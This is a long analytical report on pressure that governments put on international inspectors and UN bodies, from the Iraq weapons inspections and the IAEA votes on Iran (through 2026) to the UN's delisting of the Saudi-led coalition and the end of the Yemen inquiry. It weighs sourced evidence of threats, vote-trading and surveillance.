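ElBaradei was much more definite, reporting that after 218 inspections at 141 sites the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States had argued that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. IAEA specialists examined the design papers, purchase records and committee minutes and concluded that the tubes were for rockets, as Iraq said. Powell repeated the American claim at the same meeting, according to Democracy Now! (2003).

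ElBaradei also told the Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were "not authentic". The IAEA had compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and consulted outside experts. Sources told CNN (2003) that the president's signature on one letter looked "childlike", and that another, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier. Four days after the meeting, the CIA's internal paper *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the IAEA's conclusion. It added that the United States had supplied the documents only in February, when the IAEA asked for information, and had expressed doubts about them at the time.

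The IAEA could check the forged papers because it had the documents themselves and another government held genuine ones for comparison. This qualifies Tariq Rauf's complaint that the agency has no independent way to verify intelligence from states. A satellite image or an intercepted call is much harder to test when its source is concealed. Blix responded by reporting only evidence that inspectors could examine and present publicly. He still wanted tips, and said on 7 March that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. One tip had led his teams to a private house containing papers on uranium enrichment, while others had led to sites with nothing illegal.

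### Pressure on the inspectors and the Council

American officials tried to discredit the inspectors. In March 2004 a speaker from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, said that top officials had portrayed the inspections as a "sham" and that the American public still saw them that way. Such criticism makes inspectors' reports easier to disregard, though it is not in itself indirect pressure.

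The best evidence of pressure concerns the Security Council's members. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution to authorise war. The Independent explained that they needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto. Several members were undecided. On 31 January 2003 Frank Koza, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, wrote to colleagues and asked for British help in monitoring those delegations. He wrote, in a message quoted by CBS News, that the NSA was "mounting a surge" to learn how members planned to vote, their negotiating positions and their "alliances/ dependencies". The last item matters most here because a government that wants to link a vote to aid or trade has to know what the voting country depends on.

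The Observer, a British newspaper, published the message on 2 March. Lists of the targets differ slightly. The New Statesman names Angola, Bulgaria, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea and Pakistan, and says Mexico later proved to be a target too. The Los Angeles Times (2003) noted that the Observer had posted only the text, not a copy of the original, and the White House spokesman refused to comment, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Top Secret Document Reveals U.S. Spying on U.N. Delegates*. The best reason to believe the message was genuine is that the British government prosecuted Katharine Gun, the British intelligence employee who leaked it, and it would have had little reason to charge her over a forgery. It dropped the case in February 2004, as Statewatch's *GCHQ Iraq War Bugging Operations (Links)* records.

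There is less evidence of what Washington offered or threatened. Informed Comment (2004), an American academic's blog, quotes the Guardian as saying that the undecided states were under "intense pressure", but the passage mentions no loan or penalty. The White House denied trading anything for votes. Koza's message shows that the United States was collecting the information it would need for such bargains, but it doesn't show that any were made.

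The operation may have backfired. Informed Comment suggested that the leak put some undecided members off the resolution. In 2004 the Observer reported that surveillance had helped derail a compromise resolution in the weeks before the war, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Scandal on Pre-War U.N. Spying by U.S. Now Mushrooming* (2004). Both claims are hard to verify because several of these governments had their own reasons to oppose an early war.

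### An invasion without a finding

The sponsors never put the second resolution to a vote. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day. Also on 19 March, Blix presented the Council with a plan for the rest of the inspections. The Council "naturally took no decision" on it, he recalled in April in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003).

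The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then searched the occupied country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, led it when it published its main report in 2004. *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* (Pomper, 2005) noted that American inspectors also confirmed ElBaradei's conclusion that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear weapons programme. Blix had said throughout only that weapons might exist and that Iraq had to account for them. The survey justified his caution, but he had not reached a conclusion that it could confirm.

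The pressure did not change what either man reported. Blix's accounts became more favourable to Iraq between January and March, while the United States was pressing hardest for unfavourable ones. He attributed the change to specific Iraqi actions, such as the destruction of missiles. He also ruled against Iraq when his experts' calculations required it.

The United States ignored the inspectors' reports instead of getting them changed. A state with the means to act alone can ignore a finding, but to change one it has to persuade or coerce the inspectors or the members who vote on their work. If it succeeds, other governments may rely on a false conclusion. In Iraq, the inspectors' statements remained on the record, and anyone could later compare them with what the Iraq Survey Group found. But the invasion ended Blix's work before he could answer the main questions, which he had expected to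 do within months. Rules that protect inspectors from threats and bribes would not have prevented this.

### The case for the threat of force

Supporters of the American policy can reply, with good reason, that there would have been no inspections without the threat of invasion. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors for nearly three years. By Blix's account, it agreed to admit them in September 2002 only after appeals by the UN Secretary-General and Arab states and pressure from the United States and others. On 7 March 2003 he said that the inspectors' easy access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure", and ElBaradei gave a similar explanation for Iraq's recent help. UNMOVIC later listed military, economic and political backing among the requirements for successful inspections.

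The threat of force convincingly explains how the inspectors got into Iraq, but it does not justify pressing them over their findings. A threat against the inspected state produces evidence, whereas pressure on an inspector or a voting government can distort how they judge it. Council members disagreed about how to respond to Iraq's new cooperation. According to the UN summary of the 7 March meeting, some thought Iraq had disarmed only because force was imminent and had made no real decision to comply. Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, argued that the inspections were working and should therefore continue. Both could have been right about Iraq's behaviour. The dispute was over how long to keep up the threat without carrying it out, and the United States was not willing to wait the months that Blix had asked for.

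### The attempt to replace ElBaradei

ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005. In December 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported, citing three unnamed American officials, that the American government had intercepted dozens of his phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for reasons to remove him. Those who had read the intercepts said the calls contained no evidence of wrongdoing, though some in the government thought he sounded too sympathetic to Iran. The CIA refused to comment. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had always assumed that such eavesdropping took place.

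In public, the United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei by citing a non-binding recommendation that heads of UN bodies serve no more than two terms. Powell called it a good rule but admitted that governments had broken it more often than they had followed it. ElBaradei's two immediate predecessors had served 20 and 16 years. Diplomats told Reuters that Washington's real objection was that it thought him soft on Iraq and Iran (*International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) unanimously approves third term for Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2005).

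John Bolton, who had run the campaign against Bustani at the OPCW, also led the campaign against ElBaradei's return. Lawrence Wilkerson, Powell's former chief of staff, told Senate staff that Bolton had made sure everyone knew "the maximum power of the United States" would be used against them if ElBaradei returned. If Wilkerson was right, Bolton was threatening the governments that would vote. Wilkerson was well placed to know, but he was hostile to Bolton, since Powell and Bolton had disagreed about how hard to push.

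The voting rules favoured the United States more than they had in Bustani's case, because it needed only a little over a third of the IAEA's 35-member Board to block a reappointment, but it still failed to block ElBaradei's. According to The Japan Times Weekly (2004), American officials approached possible rivals, including Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, who confirmed the approach to reporters but wasn't interested. Even Britain was reluctant to join what it saw as revenge over Iraq. JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005) reported that the United States seemed to be alone on the Board when it formally opposed the reappointment in April 2005. The Board postponed its decision until June.

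ElBaradei met Powell's successor, Condoleezza Rice, in Washington on 9 June, and the United States dropped its objection. The Board approved him by consensus four days later. A Western diplomat quoted by Dawn said that Washington had backed him "in exchange for what it hopes will be a tougher stance on Iran", but did not say that ElBaradei had promised one. According to an IAEA transcript, when a reporter asked ElBaradei whether there had been a deal, he said that the Americans had joined the consensus because an overwhelming majority of the Board wanted him to stay.

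## The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings on Iran, 2005–2026

In September 2005, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted on whether Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors check that a country's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. India voted against Iran while waiting for the US Congress to approve a US-India nuclear deal. American politicians and diplomats publicly linked the vote to the deal, so the case is much better documented than most alleged vote-buying. Two decades later, Iran was putting pressure on the agency itself by setting its own conditions for inspectors' access to its nuclear sites.

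### What the secretariat reports and what the Board decides

As at the OPCW, the IAEA's secretariat reports the facts and member states judge them. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, the Board decides whether a state is in non-compliance. It decides by a simple majority of votes cast, and abstentions do not count.

The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, separates the Director General's conclusions from the Board's finding. Director General Rafael Grossi had concluded that Iran did not declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. He could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside inspection, and he could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The Board noted these conclusions, then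 found on its own authority that Iran's failures constituted non-compliance and raised questions for the UN Security Council.

The Board also chooses when to find a state in non-compliance. Its 2005 resolution relied on breaches that the secretariat had described in November 2003, so governments had known the main facts for almost two years before they called the breaches non-compliance. The 2025 finding came after the Board had passed five resolutions since 2020 asking Iran to cooperate. A government can therefore influence the timing and wording of a finding without disputing any of the agency's measurements.

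### The nuclear deal and India's two votes

India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so American law blocked civil nuclear trade with it. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek to change the law, which only Congress could do.

On 8 September the House International Relations Committee held a hearing on the deal. Varadarajan (2005) published excerpts in the Indian newspaper The Hindu, under the title *A revealing transcript*. India's foreign minister, Natwar Singh, had just been reported in Tehran as opposing any referral of Iran to the Security Council. Tom Lantos, a Democratic member of the committee who supported the deal, said that "anything less than full support" for referral would imperil nuclear cooperation, and that India would "pay a very heavy price" if it refused.

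Lantos's warning carried more weight than a legislator's usually would because the deal needed votes in Congress, though he could not speak for the Bush administration. Nicholas Burns, the under secretary of state, told him the administration shared his concern and had raised Iran with Indian officials several times in the previous two weeks. Another congressman asked whether it was improper to link the two subjects. Burns called that "a fair question" and talked about India's opposition to an Iranian bomb.

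On 24 September, the Board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against, and Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan were among those abstaining, according to the tally reproduced with IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). The ballot was confidential and the list of countries comes from leaks, but India announced its own vote.

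The Embassy of India's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) sets out India's reasons. The Indian delegation said that finding Iran non-compliant was "not justified" because the draft itself acknowledged good progress in correcting Iran's breaches, and that calling the situation a threat to international peace would not be accurate. India supported the resolution anyway because the sponsors had put off the referral and left the matter with the IAEA for the time being, which gave diplomacy more time.

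India publicly disagreed with the Board's main finding, but it obtained a concession on another part of the text and voted for the whole. This makes sense as a bargain over procedure, but it meant that India was counted among the 22 governments that endorsed the finding. Anyone who read the tally as 22 independent judgments of Iran's conduct would have been misled.

The second vote was due in February 2006. Dawn's *India pressed to vote against Iran* (2006) reported an interview that the American ambassador to India, David Mulford, gave to the Press Trust of India in late January. Mulford said the United States had told India that the effect on Congress would be "devastating" if India did not support the resolution. He thought the deal would then "die in the Congress", though not because the administration wanted it to. India's foreign ministry replied that it would use its own judgment and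 "categorically" rejected any attempt to link the vote to the deal.

Mulford presented this as a forecast, not a threat. That difference matters less because the administration wanted India's vote and its ambassador made the forecast about a week before the Board met. It is unclear whether the White House itself would have punished India, because the administration also wanted the nuclear deal.

On 4 February the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. India's Ministry of External Affairs later told Parliament that India was among the 27 members in favour, with three against and five abstaining. India had welcomed the September resolution for keeping Iran's case within the agency, so that explanation could not justify its February vote. However, Iran had broken IAEA seals in January and resumed uranium enrichment research, and Russia and China, which had abstained in September,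 also voted in favour. Iran's actions, as well as Mulford's warning, may therefore have contributed to India's change of position.

### Where the word "coerced" comes from

The claim that the United States coerced India rests largely on a remark by Stephen Rademaker, who ran the State Department's arms control and non-proliferation bureaus until the end of 2006. On 15 February 2007 he told about 20 people at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi that the two Iran votes best illustrated how the nuclear deal had changed India's attitude, and added, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced." The Hindu's associate editor was in the room, and the newspaper published the editor's report the next day. *So now we know for sure…* (Varadarajan, 2007) reproduces that report.

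The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, noted that the remark at first appeared only in The Hindu and that the Times of India carried the story a day later. The quotation therefore depends mainly on one reporter's notes.

Rademaker's remark deserves to be taken seriously because he had taken part in nuclear negotiations with India. It also embarrassed the Indian government, a client of Barbour Griffith & Rogers, the Washington lobbying firm he had just joined. But he did not describe any private threat. He said that the congressional hearings had played a key role and that India's votes had "paved the way" for Congress to pass the nuclear bill in 2006. He may have used "coerced" to summarize what Lantos and Mulford had said openly. If so, the remark confirms that an official involved in the talks understood the linkage as pressure, but it adds little to what was already known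 about how the pressure worked.

Both governments denied it. *Americans disown Rademaker* (Varadarajan, 2007) reproduces a statement in which Mulford said that Rademaker was not an American official, that the statements attributed to him were "inaccurate" and that India decided such matters by its own national interests. Mulford's statement was hard to reconcile with an interview he had given a year earlier. The Hindu stood by its reporter's detailed notes. According to a Times of India article that a reader copied beneath the post, Robert Blackwill said that Rademaker had been misquoted and that there had been no coercion. Blackwill, a former ambassador to India, was by then Rademaker's colleague and also had a client to protect. After the 2005 vote, the Indian government had said that "nothing could be further from the truth" than a link between the vote and the nuclear deal.

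### India's own reasons

India might have voted against Iran even without an American warning. Burns told the House committee that India did not want another nuclear-armed state in the region, and in August 2005 India had joined a consensus resolution that expressed serious concern about Iran's nuclear work. The strongest evidence is from late 2009, when India supported another resolution against Iran, which passed by 25 votes to 3 (India's Ministry of External Affairs, *Vote in Favour of IAEA*, 2009). Congress had approved the nuclear deal the year before, so nobody could still threaten that it would fail there.

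Leaked American embassy cables from the period suggest otherwise. The Hindu obtained the cables, and New Age Islam reposted its report. According to the cables, the Indian establishment was not overly concerned about an Iranian bomb and doubted American claims that one was imminent. Indian officials worried more about losing energy supplies and influence in Afghanistan. The Americans who wrote the cables often linked the vote to the nuclear deal.

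India could also have abstained, as an opponent of the vote pointed out in the Indian Parliament. Abstaining would have shown concern about Iran without endorsing a finding that India considered unjustified. Several of India's usual partners abstained in September 2005. In *Nuclear Iran*, Kumaraswamy (2007) reported a widespread belief that both votes largely reflected India's new friendship with the United States and its hopes of closer economic and security ties.

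The deal probably led India to vote in favour rather than abstain, at least in September 2005. India's own security concerns made that choice easier to defend at home. In June 2025 and September 2026, with no comparable bargain before Congress, India abstained on resolutions against Iran. But much else in India's foreign policy changed in the 20 years between the earlier votes and these.

### A vote the majority did not need

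American pressure may have changed India's vote, but that did not change the finding, because the resolutions would have passed without India. In September 2005 the tally would have been 21 to 1 if India had abstained, and 21 to 14 if India and all 12 abstaining states had voted against. If India and every abstaining state had voted against the February 2006 resolution, it would still have passed 26 to 9.

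India's vote still had value for the sponsors. Straw (2005), in *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution*, said that "the scale of the vote" mattered as well as the resolution itself. The Board had previously dealt with Iran by consensus, and its move to a vote let Iran argue that the members were divided. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) made this argument four days later, saying that the split showed the absence of an international consensus and that the resolution was the product of pressure by "certain powers". India's support for the resolution weakened that argument, because India was a large developing country with friendly relations with Iran and had opposed referral only weeks before.

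The vote also helped the deal in Congress. Within days Lantos told another House panel that India had decided "it is more important to maintain its relationship with us" than to accommodate Iran. He called the vote a lesson for other countries and said they could now expect a "growing emphasis on quid pro quo" in American foreign policy.

### The cables about Amano

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. A year later the Guardian published American diplomatic cables about him that WikiLeaks had obtained. In July 2009, soon after his election, American diplomats in Vienna saw the months before he took office as a chance to "shape Amano's thinking". In October they reported that he had reminded their ambassador that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme.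 He had also told them he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent.

The cables are embarrassing, but they do not record a threat or an offer. They are American diplomats' summaries of what Amano said, and diplomats like to report that their meetings went well. Amano had just won with Western support and might have been flattering his backers without intending to falsify anything. If he meant what he said, the United States had less need to press him, because it had helped to elect someone who already agreed with it.

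Amano's record on Iran does not show whether he favoured the Americans. In November 2011 the secretariat published a far more detailed account of suspected weapons work than it had under ElBaradei. Critics connected the report with the cables, though the agency had been collecting the material for years. In December 2015 the secretariat concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 but that there were no credible indications of such work after 2009. Each report suited the Obama administration, which was seeking tougher sanctions in 2011 and carrying out a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, but both could also have been correct. Evidence of bias would have to come from earlier drafts or from the staff who prepared the reports.

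### From the 2025 finding to the Security Council

The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025 passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members without a vote. Jones (2025) reported in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted it. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then stopped cooperating with the agency, although it later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites.

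The dispute behind the finding long predated it, although the sequence makes the finding look like preparation for war. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the dispute concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. No evidence comparable to Mulford's interview shows that the United States offered or threatened anything to win votes in 2025. The timing may still have been political, since the sponsors chose when to ask for a finding of non-compliance.

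The Board did not immediately report Iran to the Security Council. In November 2025 it passed another resolution, by 19 votes to 3, urging Iran to apply safeguards in full and account for its uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement with the agency on how to resume inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, which again hit nuclear facilities.

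In June 2026 the Board again told Iran to declare its enriched uranium and admit inspectors. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against, eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it owed dues. Xinhua's *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026) lists India among those abstaining, along with Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and Thailand. The referral was likely to have little effect because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an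 exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

### Iran's charges of bias

Iranian officials accused both the Board and the secretariat of acting politically. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, called the September resolution a "political tool". Two days before the vote, his mission had told the agency to stop "politically influenced reporting". China, Russia and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

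Iran also alleged that Grossi had bowed to pressure and had given the Americans and Israelis confidential details of its nuclear sites. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a newsletter article largely devoted to Iran's case, repeats the charge without evidence. It also reports an Iranian claim, based on declassified American documents, that Washington threatened the agency's budget to protect Israel from full suspension after Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear installation in 1981. If the documents support that reading, they show that the United States was prepared to threaten the agency's budget, but not that anyone put such pressure on Grossi.

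Grossi also reported findings that helped Iran. On 28 October he told the Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had identified no activity aimed at repairing or rebuilding any of the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). An official trying to justify more strikes would have had little reason to volunteer this. The statement is weak evidence about his motives, though, because he could also have made it to keep his reports credible.

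Iran's fear that inspections could help an attacker deserves more attention than its complaints about tone. American intelligence exploited UNSCOM in Iraq, and the press reported that one such operation helped choose bombing targets. Even if Grossi is honest, Iran has reason to worry about who might eventually see an inspector's notes.

### Iranian pressure under the same test

Iran's threats were specific and official. The Straits Times reported that Iran warned two days before the September 2026 vote that it would retaliate if the resolution passed. Its earlier conduct made the warning credible. In June 2025 it responded to the non-compliance finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges, and that November it cancelled the inspection agreement. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* describes this as an established response to censure.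 The evidence that Iran tried to influence the Board is about as good as the evidence against the United States in 2006, since in both cases a government representative stated the likely consequences of a vote in advance.

The threats did not stop the Board from adopting resolutions. Votes in favor rose from 19 in June and November 2025 to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September, although the makeup of the 35-member Board changes each year. Iran may have delayed a referral. JNS reports that Western officials had discussed one before the June 2026 vote but left it out of the text. They may instead have left it out to protect negotiations, since the United States and Iran signed their memorandum later that month.

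Refusing access has had a much greater effect on what the agency can report. By June 2026 it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Refusal by itself acts directly on the evidence, but it becomes indirect pressure when Iran offers access in return for something it wants from the agency. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, came close to this on 29 November. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported him as saying that the agency could not demand inspections of facilities under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them. He was asking for a political statement rather than a milder finding on Iran's compliance, but if the agency issued that statement to get its inspectors back in, it would be letting a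 state it inspects set the terms of its public position.

Iran denies that it is bargaining over its obligations. Najafi said in September that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November he argued that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring confused cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The safety argument was reasonable while the fighting continued. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reported that, in the week of the September vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

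This explanation is less convincing for Iran's failure to provide updated reports on its nuclear material, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. Iran could reply that a report naming the uranium's location might guide the next attack. That concern is serious and would justify negotiating how to protect the information, but it has no obvious connection with the war reparations and release of frozen assets that Iran also wants before it will negotiate with the United States over its nuclear programme.

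American bombs and the naval blockade put pressure on Iran, the inspected state, so they do not count as indirect pressure on the finding either, whether or not they were legal. They would become pressure on the IAEA if Washington threatened the agency or its voting members to get a particular verdict. The record for 2005 and 2006 contains warnings of that kind to India, but no such evidence has emerged for the votes of 2025 and 2026. The strikes did, however, give Iran a better argument for keeping inspectors out.

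### Access at the end of 2026

In a report on 13 November, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions had been met and the war had definitively ended. He suggested the agency probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked.

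*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Citing Grossi, the four Western governments told the Board on 19 November that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed facilities. Grossi had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

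By early December, inspectors had still not returned. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site but could not go there to check.

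## Reports and reviews opposed by Saudi Arabia, China and Russia, 2016–2023

Iran could obstruct the IAEA because the nuclear sites were on its own territory, but a government that cannot block investigators' access to evidence may still try to influence what an international body does with it. In 2016 the UN removed a Saudi-led military coalition from a published list of forces that harm children, and in 2021 governments voted to close an inquiry into the coalition's war in Yemen. The UN's human rights office delayed a report on China's treatment of Uyghurs, and in 2022 governments refused to debate the report. In 2023 Russia tried to stop an anti-money-laundering body from blacklisting it.

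These outcomes differ in seriousness. Deleting a finding withdraws an official conclusion, while closing an inquiry leaves its earlier conclusions in place but prevents new ones. A delayed report can still be useful if it appears in time, and anyone can cite a report that governments refuse to discuss. None of the bodies involved is a treaty inspectorate, so Saudi Arabia, China and Russia had not promised them the kind of access members owe the OPCW or the IAEA.

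### The coalition's removal from the UN list

Each year the UN Secretary-General reports to the Security Council on violations against children in war and attaches a list of the armed forces and groups responsible. His authority comes from Council resolutions, including Resolution 1379 of 2001, which the American Society of International Law (2016) identifies as the basis for the list. UN staff collect and verify the evidence, and the Secretary-General decides whom to list without a vote by governments. Article 100 of the UN Charter directly protects his independence from governments.

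On 2 June 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon published a report that listed the Saudi-led coalition fighting Houthi rebels in Yemen for killing and maiming children and attacking schools and hospitals. The report attributed 60 per cent of Yemen's child casualties in 2015 to the coalition, or 510 children killed and 667 wounded.

Four days later Ban's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, told reporters that Saudi Arabia and others had protested. According to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, he said the UN might list states separately from terrorist groups and would welcome new information from the coalition, but was looking at changing "not the content but the format of the list". When a reporter asked whether the coalition could stay on the list, he replied that the report was out and only its presentation was under discussion.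 Later that day Ban removed the coalition from the list "pending the conclusions of" a joint review with Saudi Arabia, according to Amnesty International's *An Open Letter to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (2016).

Ban explained his decision on 9 June. According to the United Nations' *Full Transcript of Secretary-General's Press Encounter*, he said he had to weigh the harm to millions of other children if countries stopped funding many UN programmes, "as was suggested to me", and called it unacceptable for member states to exert "undue pressure". Heads of organisations rarely describe such threats publicly while in office. Ban did not say who had made the suggestion, and Metro US's *U.N. chief blasts Saudi pressure after Yemen coalition blacklisting* noted that he had not specifically accused the Saudis of threatening to cut funds. Unnamed diplomats did accuse them. The Wire reported that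 Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Bangladesh had also contacted Ban's office to complain, and that diplomats said Egypt, Kuwait and Qatar had done the same.

Saudi Arabia denied making any threat. Its ambassador, Abdallah al-Mouallimi, said threats were "not in our genes" and that his government had made its point firmly but without intimidation, VOA reported. He told reporters it would make no sense to punish Palestinian refugees for a mistake by the UN secretariat (CNN, 2016). He also complained that the UN had not consulted his government. Dujarric replied that the UN had briefed the Saudi and Yemeni governments on the report in March, according to Newsweek Pakistan.

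Ban's account is more convincing than the denial, although he gave no names. He said that he stood by the report and that its content would not change, so new evidence cannot explain the removal. The complaint about appearing beside terrorist groups cannot explain it either, because his spokesman had already suggested a way to address that complaint while keeping the coalition on the list. Ban also damaged his own reputation by admitting that money had affected his decision. A joint review would have been a reasonable way to check disputed figures if he had kept the coalition on the list until the review finished.

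It is harder to say whether Ban was right to give in. He had to weigh one entry in an annex against aid for children in several countries, and a senior UN official described the choice to reporters as one between "plague and cholera". The text of the report, including its casualty figures, stayed public. But Amnesty International called the decision a dangerous precedent and said the UN had never before removed a state it had already listed. A government that saw the threat succeed could reasonably expect another one to work.

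Critics compared the decision with the 2015 report, from which Ban had left out Israel despite credible allegations that its forces had killed hundreds of children in Gaza. A journalist suggested to Ban that he had dropped Israel before publication, after talks with the Israelis and Americans, and Ban did not answer that part of the question. If the journalist was right, the earlier decision was much easier to conceal, because anyone can compare two published versions of a list, but a change made before publication becomes visible only if someone leaks a draft.

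The coalition's removal was conditional and later reversed, although Mouallimi had called it "final, irreversible and unconditional". In August 2016 Ban told the Security Council that the review was continuing and that he still had "very strong concerns", according to NDTV. DW's *Yemen's dead and injured children haunt Saudi-led war* (2020) recounts that his successor, António Guterres, put the coalition back on the list, where it stayed for three years. The later listing was milder because it was in a new section for parties that had taken steps to protect children, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

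Guterres removed the coalition again in June 2020, citing a "sustained significant decrease" in child casualties from air strikes. According to Egypt Independent, he said he would monitor the coalition for a year and could relist it. But Nichols (2020) reported in *Saudi-led coalition cut from U.N. blacklist of warring parties killing children* that it had still killed or injured 222 children in 2019. Human Rights Watch (2020) accused Guterres of ignoring grave violations by powerful countries. His decision may have been too generous, but he gave a reason that others could check against the figures, and nobody has produced evidence of a threat like the one Ban described.

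The United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2026), published in June, does not list the Saudi-led coalition. A truce in April 2022 largely stopped the coalition's air campaign, so its absence is not in itself suspicious. The list does include the Houthis and pro-government militias in Yemen. It now separates state forces from non-state armed groups, as Dujarric suggested in 2016. It also names the Israeli and Russian armed forces, so powerful states cannot count on being left off.

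The Watchlist on Children and Armed Conflict's *UN* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, still finds the list inconsistent, noting that Yemen's armed forces are missing even though the UN verified that they and their allies had recruited 135 children. Guterres complains in the same report of "persistent efforts by some Member States to undermine independent human rights monitoring" but does not name the states. He also says that funding cuts and the withdrawal of peacekeepers have reduced the UN's capacity to verify violations.

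### The end of the Yemen inquiry

Ban could remove the coalition on his own authority, but closing the UN's inquiry into the war in Yemen required a vote in the Human Rights Council, whose 47 member governments the General Assembly elects. The Council sets up investigations by resolution, usually for a fixed period. Its investigators have no treaty right to enter a country, and its resolutions do not legally bind states. An inquiry ends automatically if the Council does not renew its mandate, so its opponents do not need to pass a resolution to abolish it.

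Saudi Arabia helped to stop a Dutch proposal for an independent inquiry into Yemen in 2015. When Canada and the Netherlands led another attempt in September 2017, Saudi Arabia wrote to other governments, warning that sending international investigators to Yemen could "negatively affect" trade and diplomatic ties with the kingdom. The Associated Press obtained the letter, and *The Latest Saudi Attempt to Conceal War Crimes in Yemen*, an article in The American Conservative that is strongly critical of the kingdom, quotes the agency's report. The letter is better evidence than the unattributed budget threats in the Bustani case because it is a written warning from the accused state.

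Some European governments had wanted a commission of inquiry like the one for Syria. IBTimes UK's *UK to block UN probe into Yemen war* reported that Britain was expected not to support one, and linked its position to the Saudi threats. The Council instead agreed by consensus to appoint a Group of Eminent Experts to investigate abuses by all sides since September 2014 and identify those responsible. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates supported the compromise. The letter may have helped them obtain a less formal body than a commission, but the experts still had a serious mandate and went on to document abuses by both the coalition and the Houthis.

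On 7 October 2021 the Netherlands asked the Council to renew the group for two years. Bahrain, a member of the coalition, called for a vote, and the renewal failed by 21 votes to 18, with seven abstentions and Ukraine absent. Britain, France and Germany voted for it, while China, Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Venezuela voted against. Saudi Arabia had no seat on the Council, and the United States was only an observer. The resolution was the first to fail in the Council's 15-year history, according to Middle East Eye's *Yemen war*.

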